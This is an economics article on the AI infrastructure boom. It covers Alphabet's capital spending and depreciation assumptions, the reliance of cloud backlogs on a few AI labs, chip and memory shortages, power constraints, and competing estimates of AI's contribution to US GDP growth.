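The last column reflects an accounting assumption about how long the equipment will last. Changing that assumption from three years to six turns a reported annual loss of $3.3 billion into a profit of $13.3 billion, although the company still pays $100 billion at the start and collects $30 billion a year. Its tax bill need not change, because tax law has its own depreciation schedules. If the company assumes six years but scraps the equipment after three, it must charge the remaining $50 billion of cost against profit at once.

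Alphabet generally assumes that servers and networking equipment, which made up about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter, last six years. The rest went to data centers, which it assumes last seven to 40 years. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment lasts four years. If Alphabet buys $130 billion of servers in a year, using a four-year life instead of six would add $10.8 billion to its annual depreciation. If it bought the same amount every year, the added depreciation would reach about $43 billion by the fourth year, more than a quarter of its current annual operating income.

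### Is Alphabet's spending paying so far?

The same method gives a rough target for Alphabet, assuming capex of $200 billion, the middle of its 2026 guidance, with $130 billion going to servers and $70 billion to data centers that last 20 years. To earn 10 percent on that spending, Alphabet needs about $38 billion a year after running costs if the servers last six years, and about $60 billion if they last three. With six-year servers, depreciation is about $25 billion of the $38 billion, which leaves a target of roughly $13 billion a year in additional operating profit.

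Cloud alone has passed that mark. Between the first and third quarters, its quarterly operating income rose by an annualized $18 billion. The whole company's rose by only about $3.5 billion on the same basis, because of the research costs and the weaker result at Google Services. The company's third-quarter operating income was 30 percent higher than a year earlier, and most of that gain had come by the first quarter.

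Neither comparison shows whether the spending will pay off. Alphabet had barely started using the equipment it bought in the third quarter, so the earnings from it will come later. Some of Cloud's growth came from selling Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), to customers for their own sites, and those sales bring in money without using Google's data centers. Alphabet also uses its servers for search, YouTube and the Gemini app, which has a billion users, and it does not report how much those products would earn without AI.

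### Cloud demand and the fear of underinvesting

Cloud demand is the best argument for continuing to build. Cloud's revenue growth accelerated in each quarter of 2026, from 63 percent to 82 percent and then 103 percent. Alphabet expects to turn just over 55 percent of its $561 billion backlog into revenue within 24 months, or at least $154 billion a year. That is about 25 percent more than Cloud's annualized third-quarter revenue, before counting any new contracts.

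This growth helps explain Pichai's view that underinvesting is the greater risk. A company without enough chips turns away customers, who may sign long contracts with a rival. If it has too many, it can delay its next order until demand catches up, which should not take long while Cloud is doubling every year.

But waiting costs more when equipment ages quickly. If $100 billion of equipment lasts six years and stands idle for the first, it must bring in $29.0 billion in each of the remaining five years to earn 10 percent, up from $23.0 billion. If it lasts only three years and stands idle for the first, it must bring in $63.4 billion in each of the other two. The argument is therefore stronger for buildings and power connections, which can stand idle until customers arrive, than for chips.

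Alphabet is also losing the option to delay its spending. Its purchase commitments nearly tripled from $332 billion at the end of March to $924 billion at the end of September, while its Cloud backlog grew by 21 percent. According to 凤凰网, Alphabet expects its capital expenditure to pass $300 billion in 2027.

### A few large customers

The value of the backlog depends on whether the customers can pay. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, described "extraordinary demand" from AI labs, financial firms and other businesses. The labs are the riskiest customers because most of them spend far more than they earn.

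Anthropic is both a major customer for Google's chips and one of Alphabet's investments. In April, Anthropic announced a deal for "multiple gigawatts" of TPUs, according to *Google is now a glorified venture-capital fund* (2026). Alphabet already owned an estimated 14 percent of Anthropic when it committed another $40 billion to the company that month. If Anthropic ran out of money, Alphabet would lose future orders and much of the value of its stake, and it would have to find other users for the computing power. Alphabet told investors it had made a "limited number" of agreements to supply TPU hardware on this scale and would record most of the revenue in 2027.

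Other hyperscalers depend on the same few labs. Amazon has agreements to supply Anthropic with up to five gigawatts of its Trainium chips and OpenAI with about two. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and it also accounts for a large share of Oracle's contracts. A setback at either lab would reduce several companies' backlogs at once, so those backlogs are not separate evidence of demand.

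The economist Dean Baker raises the question of final demand, meaning purchases by the households and businesses that use AI. When Anthropic rents a Google server, Google makes a sale, but the money has to come from Anthropic's customers or investors. Investors can cover what customers don't pay only as long as they expect customers to pay the full cost eventually.

The AI part of the four largest hyperscalers' 2026 plans comes to about $555 billion. To meet the target for Alphabet on that spending, the four companies would need enough final demand to earn about $106 billion a year after running costs if their servers last six years, or $168 billion if they last three. Those amounts cover one year's construction, and each further year adds to them. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $24 billion a year in early 2026, and Microsoft put its AI business at $37 billion a year, up 123 percent.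 The two figures partly overlap because OpenAI is one of Microsoft's customers.

These numbers show a large gap, but they omit revenue. Better ad targeting can help Google and Meta pay for AI without anyone buying an AI product, and businesses pay Google Cloud directly. Baker's question is hard to answer from company accounts because the hyperscalers do not separate sales to end users from sales to investor-funded AI labs.

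### How large a gain the spending implies

In a June 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter of the investment firm Point72 asked how much more productive AI must become to justify what the five hyperscalers are spending.

The Wachters' calculation starts in 2022, when the five companies spent $155 billion. If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and the companies were only replacing what wore out, they owned $620 billion worth. From 2024 through 2027 they will have spent $2,452 billion, including the Wachters' estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027.

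In the model, the amount of equipment a company wants rises in proportion to its productivity. If productivity in the AI sector jumps by a factor *m*, the companies want 620*m* billion dollars of equipment. In the first of the four years, they must replace $155 billion of worn-out equipment and add another 620(*m* − 1) billion dollars' worth. In each of the remaining three years, they must replace a quarter of the larger stock. These purchases total $2,452 billion when *m* is about 2.7.

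Wachter and Wachter write that the companies "risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow commensurately". Their figure of 2.7 is for productivity, and they give no separate percentage for profit. In their model, however, the AI sector's earnings before investment grow in the same proportion as productivity once the equipment is in place. The spending therefore requires those earnings to reach about 2.7 times their pre-boom level, an increase of roughly 170 percent.

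The result does not depend on the return investors demand, as long as that return stays the same, because the model compares the amount of equipment that companies want before and after the jump. But it depends heavily on the assumption that managers are investing sensibly. The model infers a productivity gain from the spending, so it cannot show that the gain is real. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this. Managers may be caught up in a bubble, as they were when they laid too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s, and the 2.7 figure would then reflect their optimism.

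The companies may also be overbuilding because they are racing one another and fear investing too little. If each expects to win most of the same market, their combined spending will exceed what the market can support, even if AI is as useful as they hope.

To account for competition among the companies, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. The required gain was 2.0 times for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. They assumed that Alphabet would spend $180 billion in 2026 and $255 billion in 2027. If it instead spends $200 billion and $300 billion, which is closer to its current plans, its required gain rises to about 3.4 times.

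## Chips, power and the effect on economic growth

Much of the money that Alphabet and its rivals spend on equipment ends up with chipmakers. In the Slate Money episode of May 16, 2026, Salmon, Peck and Spiers discussed how AI is making semiconductor chips the "It Girl of the global economy", according to the description in Slate's *We Need to Talk About Kevin (Warsh)* (2026). They also discussed President Trump's visit to China and how it might affect the balance of power in AI between the two countries.

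Axios' *Everything is chips now* (2026) had used the "It Girl" phrase three days earlier, almost a year after Salmon left the site. The episode description doesn't include Salmon's views on why chips are scarce, who profits or what the boom means for the United States and China. Other reporting addresses all three questions.

### Why chips are scarce

Computing power normally gets cheaper over time, but by the spring of 2026, demand from AI was pushing up prices for everything from the most advanced processors to the older chips used in cars and industrial machinery. "Even older chips are now appreciating in value as an asset", Kelly Littlepage, the founder of the market-design company OneChronos, told Axios. That helps hyperscalers that assume their servers will last six years, at least while the shortage continues.

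Chipmakers cannot raise output quickly. The Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that a factory for the most advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars and needs expertise that few companies have. A handful of companies therefore dominate each stage of production and earn high profit margins.

The shortage is especially severe in memory, the chips that hold the data a processor is working on. Ordinary computers use DRAM, and AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which delivers data much faster. Both are made from silicon wafers, and memory factories can produce only a fixed number a year. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the three big memory makers had shifted wafers to HBM because it was the most profitable product. Servers now take 60 to 70 percent of all memory, up from about 30 percent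 before the boom, which leaves less for phones, laptops and game consoles.

Contrary Research reports that the industry's supply of DRAM fell from 9.5 weeks in July 2025 to three weeks by early December. By February 2026, prices had risen more than 600 percent for DRAM and more than 500 percent for NAND, the chips that store data when the power is off.

### How scarcity moves money to chipmakers

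Suppose a hyperscaler plans to buy $100 billion of servers, including $20 billion of memory, and the price of memory doubles. The same servers now cost $120 billion. The company can keep to its budget and get only 83 percent of the servers it wanted, or raise its capex by 20 percent and get no extra computing power. If it pays more, the additional $20 billion goes to memory makers whose costs have barely changed, so nearly all of it is profit. Meta's decision in April to raise its capex guidance, mainly because components cost more, fits this pattern.

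Actual prices rose at about that pace. *The Memory Tax*, a newsletter article, reports that contract prices for DRAM rose by as much as 98 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and that the research firm TrendForce expected a further rise of 58 to 63 percent. Together those increases would more than triple the price. According to a Fortune headline in June, sales at Micron, the American memory maker, grew 346 percent.

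Micron has also protected itself against a fall in demand by signing sixteen "take-or-pay" agreements, which oblige customers to pay for a minimum quantity even if they no longer want it. According to *The Memory Tax*, the agreements guarantee about $100 billion of revenue, and customers are paying about $22 billion of it before Micron makes the chips. If AI demand is weaker than expected, the buyers will bear much of the loss, provided they can still pay.

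The shortage hurts smaller buyers more than hyperscalers. Lee (2026) argued in a January Bloomberg column, *The AI Memory Crunch Is Coming for Your Wallet*, that only the largest and richest hyperscalers could buy their way out of the shortage. High chip prices reduce hyperscalers' free cash flow but may also keep smaller competitors from building data centers.

Processors are also expensive, and one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips can cost as much as a new Tesla Model 3, according to Fortune (2026). Chipmakers' shareholders have done very well. The 30 companies in the PHLX semiconductor index were worth 4 percent as much as the whole S&P 500 when ChatGPT launched in 2022, and 16 percent as much by May 2026. That month, the exchange operator CME Group announced a futures market for computing power, where buyers could fix a price in advance.

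### The United States, China and Taiwan

Nvidia's Jensen Huang joined Trump's delegation to Beijing that month. The United States leads in the most advanced AI chips, while China has critical minerals and makes many of the basic chips used in other equipment. In a report cited by Axios, Deutsche Bank expects neither country to become self-sufficient soon.

Both countries are also exposed to events in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in January that a blockade of the island or the destruction of its factories would be "an economic apocalypse". Hyperscalers cannot yet spread their supply of advanced chips across many countries, as they can with their data centers.

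### Why electricity can delay a data center

A company that has its chips still needs power to run them. AI data centers use far more electricity for their size than older ones, and many existing buildings cannot handle the load without extensive retrofits. A developer may also need new generators and transmission lines, and permits for them. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) considers access to power and suitable sites to be as important to the expansion as better chips and models.

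Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, of which roughly two-thirds, or $27 billion, is for computing equipment. If that equipment has a useful life of six years and sits unused for one year while newer chips come out, the owner loses about $4.5 billion of its value.

Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico has faced one such delay, and Krugman still listed its missing permits as an obstacle in late October 2026. New York went further on July 14, when Governor Kathy Hochul imposed the first statewide moratorium on large data centers, for one year. Hochul cited rising utility rates, according to Axios' *AI continues to pressure power prices* (2026). The moratorium will run until July 2027 unless the state changes it.

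Prices on the largest American grid, PJM, help explain the opposition. PJM pays generators to keep power ready for peak demand, and the price has reached $325 per megawatt per day. For a one-gigawatt campus, that comes to about $119 million a year, or 0.3 percent of what the campus costs to build. A hyperscaler can easily afford it, but the charge also adds to the power bills of the 67 million people PJM serves.

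The shortage could become much larger. *The New Standard Oil* (Blakeley, 2026) reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that by 2028 US data centers will have 30 to 40 percent less electricity than they need, a gap equal to the regular demand of about six New York Cities. The estimate allows for more efficient chips, but Blakeley notes that cheaper computing can increase total power use by attracting more customers.

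Any such forecast depends on companies building and using the data centers they have planned. In *AI Electricity use*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, John Q (2026) argues that people's actual use of AI needs little electricity, and would still need little after high but plausible growth, but that the growth needed to justify AI companies' valuations would require an enormous amount. If John Q is right, a severe power shortage would mean that demand for AI was growing as much as investors hope.

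### How data-center spending enters GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces. Statisticians can calculate it by adding up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If a firm buys $100 billion of equipment, $70 billion of it from abroad, investment rises by $100 billion, but GDP rises by only $30 billion after subtracting the $70 billion of imports. The subtraction removes foreign production that was included in the investment figure, and does not mean that the imports make the country poorer.

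Growth depends on how spending changes from one year to the next. The table continues the example, with the same share of imports every year and no purchases by the firm before the first year.

| Year | Equipment bought | Imported | Contribution to GDP | Effect on GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | +$30 billion |
| 2 | $100 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | none |
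| 3 | $150 billion | $105 billion | $45 billion | +$15 billion |
| 4 | $100 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | –$15 billion |

The firm adds nothing to growth in the second year because it spends the same amount as in the first. In the fourth year it still spends $100 billion, but it reduces growth because it spent more the year before.

Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, applies the distinction to the five hyperscalers. Their capex rose from just under $80 billion in the first quarter of 2025, about 1 percent of American GDP, to about $150 billion a year later, about 2 percent. Nominal GDP grew 6 percent over those 12 months, and the increase in capex appears to account for about one percentage point of that.

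That is a sixth of the growth, and probably an overestimate. If 70 percent of the additional equipment came from abroad, the contribution would be only 0.3 points. The companies' reported capex also includes data centers they build in other countries. Klein doubts that anyone can say how much the boom is adding to growth, because company accounts do not match the government's categories.

Some claims about AI spending confuse its level with its growth. Latitude Media wrote in a podcast episode description that AI infrastructure investment in the first half of 2025 "outpaced all U.S. consumer spending". Consumer spending is about two-thirds of the economy, and AI investment was nowhere near that. The claim probably comes from comparing how much each contributed to growth. J.P. Morgan estimated that AI-related capex added 1.1 percentage points, while consumer spending added an average of about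 1.05 points over the same two quarters.

### Did AI account for 92 percent of growth?

The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 92 percent of the increase in demand in the first half of 2025. Others have repeated this figure as AI's share of economic growth, but those categories include office computers and ordinary business software, and the calculation does not subtract imports.

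The percentage is also high because growth was weak. GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6 percent in the first quarter and grew at 3.8 percent in the second, an average of 1.6 percent. Ninety-two percent of that is about 1.5 percentage points. By the same method, consumer spending accounts for about 66 percent of growth. The two shares add up to well over 100 percent because other parts of GDP, including imports, subtracted from growth, so the 92 percent does not mean that everything else contributed only 8 percent.

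Carpinelli and colleagues took similar official figures for technology investment and subtracted technology imports. Imports of computers and related equipment had surged along with investment, and many of the servers came from Mexico and Vietnam. After the subtraction, technology contributed almost 0.3 percentage points to growth in the first quarter, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that this was around 20 percent of growth over the nine months. The same contributions amount to about 28 percent of growth in the first half, the period Furman's figure covers.

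Subtracting imports may understate the boom's contribution to growth. A server that arrives in March and goes into use in May counts as an import in the first quarter but as fixed investment only in the second. Official statistics may also miss some of the income that American chip designers earn on hardware made abroad.

The paper's second method measures value added, which is what an industry produces minus the inputs it buys from others. This includes services sold from existing data centers as well as new investment. By this measure, technology industries accounted for about 40 percent of growth in the first half of 2025, although much of their output is unrelated to AI.

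| What the estimate counts | Period | Imports removed? | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-processing equipment and software | First half of 2025 | No | 92% |
| Technology investment | First nine months of 2025 | Yes | About 20% |
| Value added by technology industries | First half of 2025 | Yes | About 40% |
| Capex of the five hyperscalers | Year to first quarter of 2026 | No | About one-sixth |

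Carpinelli and colleagues expect sales of AI services to become as important to GDP as the construction. They calculate that a rack of 72 Nvidia processors costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, with running costs of only $0.2 million, so it would pay for itself within about a year. This assumes that customers rent the rack all the time at list prices, but large customers negotiate their own contracts.

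GDP statistics cannot settle Baker's question about final demand either. When OpenAI rents Amazon's computers to train a model, statisticians can count the cost as investment in research, so GDP rises even if the model never makes any money.

### Bivens's objection

Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, disputes the related claim that only AI spending kept the United States out of recession in early 2025. By his count in the institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*, equipment, software, research and development, and the construction of data centers and power facilities together added 0.76 percentage points to growth in the first half of 2025.

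However, the same kinds of investment had added about 0.4 points in an average year between 2007 and 2019, before the AI boom. Bivens therefore attributes only the difference, about 0.35 points, to AI. Subtracting imports would reduce that figure further, and he thinks they could easily make up a third or more of the equipment. Some AI spending also replaces other technology investment that companies would have made anyway.

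This is a better test of the recession claim than any share-of-growth figure, because it estimates how much investment there would have been without AI. The estimate still depends on which years are chosen as normal, and 2007 to 2019 includes a deep recession and a slow recovery.

Bivens also found little sign of financial fragility, because companies were still paying for most of their investment out of profits. That part of his argument is out of date, since Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the five hyperscalers' capex will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026.

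Bivens thinks the stock market has supported the economy more than capex has, because people spend more when their shares rise. American households own about $40 trillion of shares, so they would lose $10 trillion if prices fell by a quarter. If they spent two cents less for each dollar lost, which is the usual estimate, consumption would fall by $200 billion, or about 0.65 percent of GDP. If the hyperscalers' capex fell from 2 percent of GDP back to 1 percent, and 70 percent of the lost purchases were imports, the direct loss would be about 0.3 percent of GDP.
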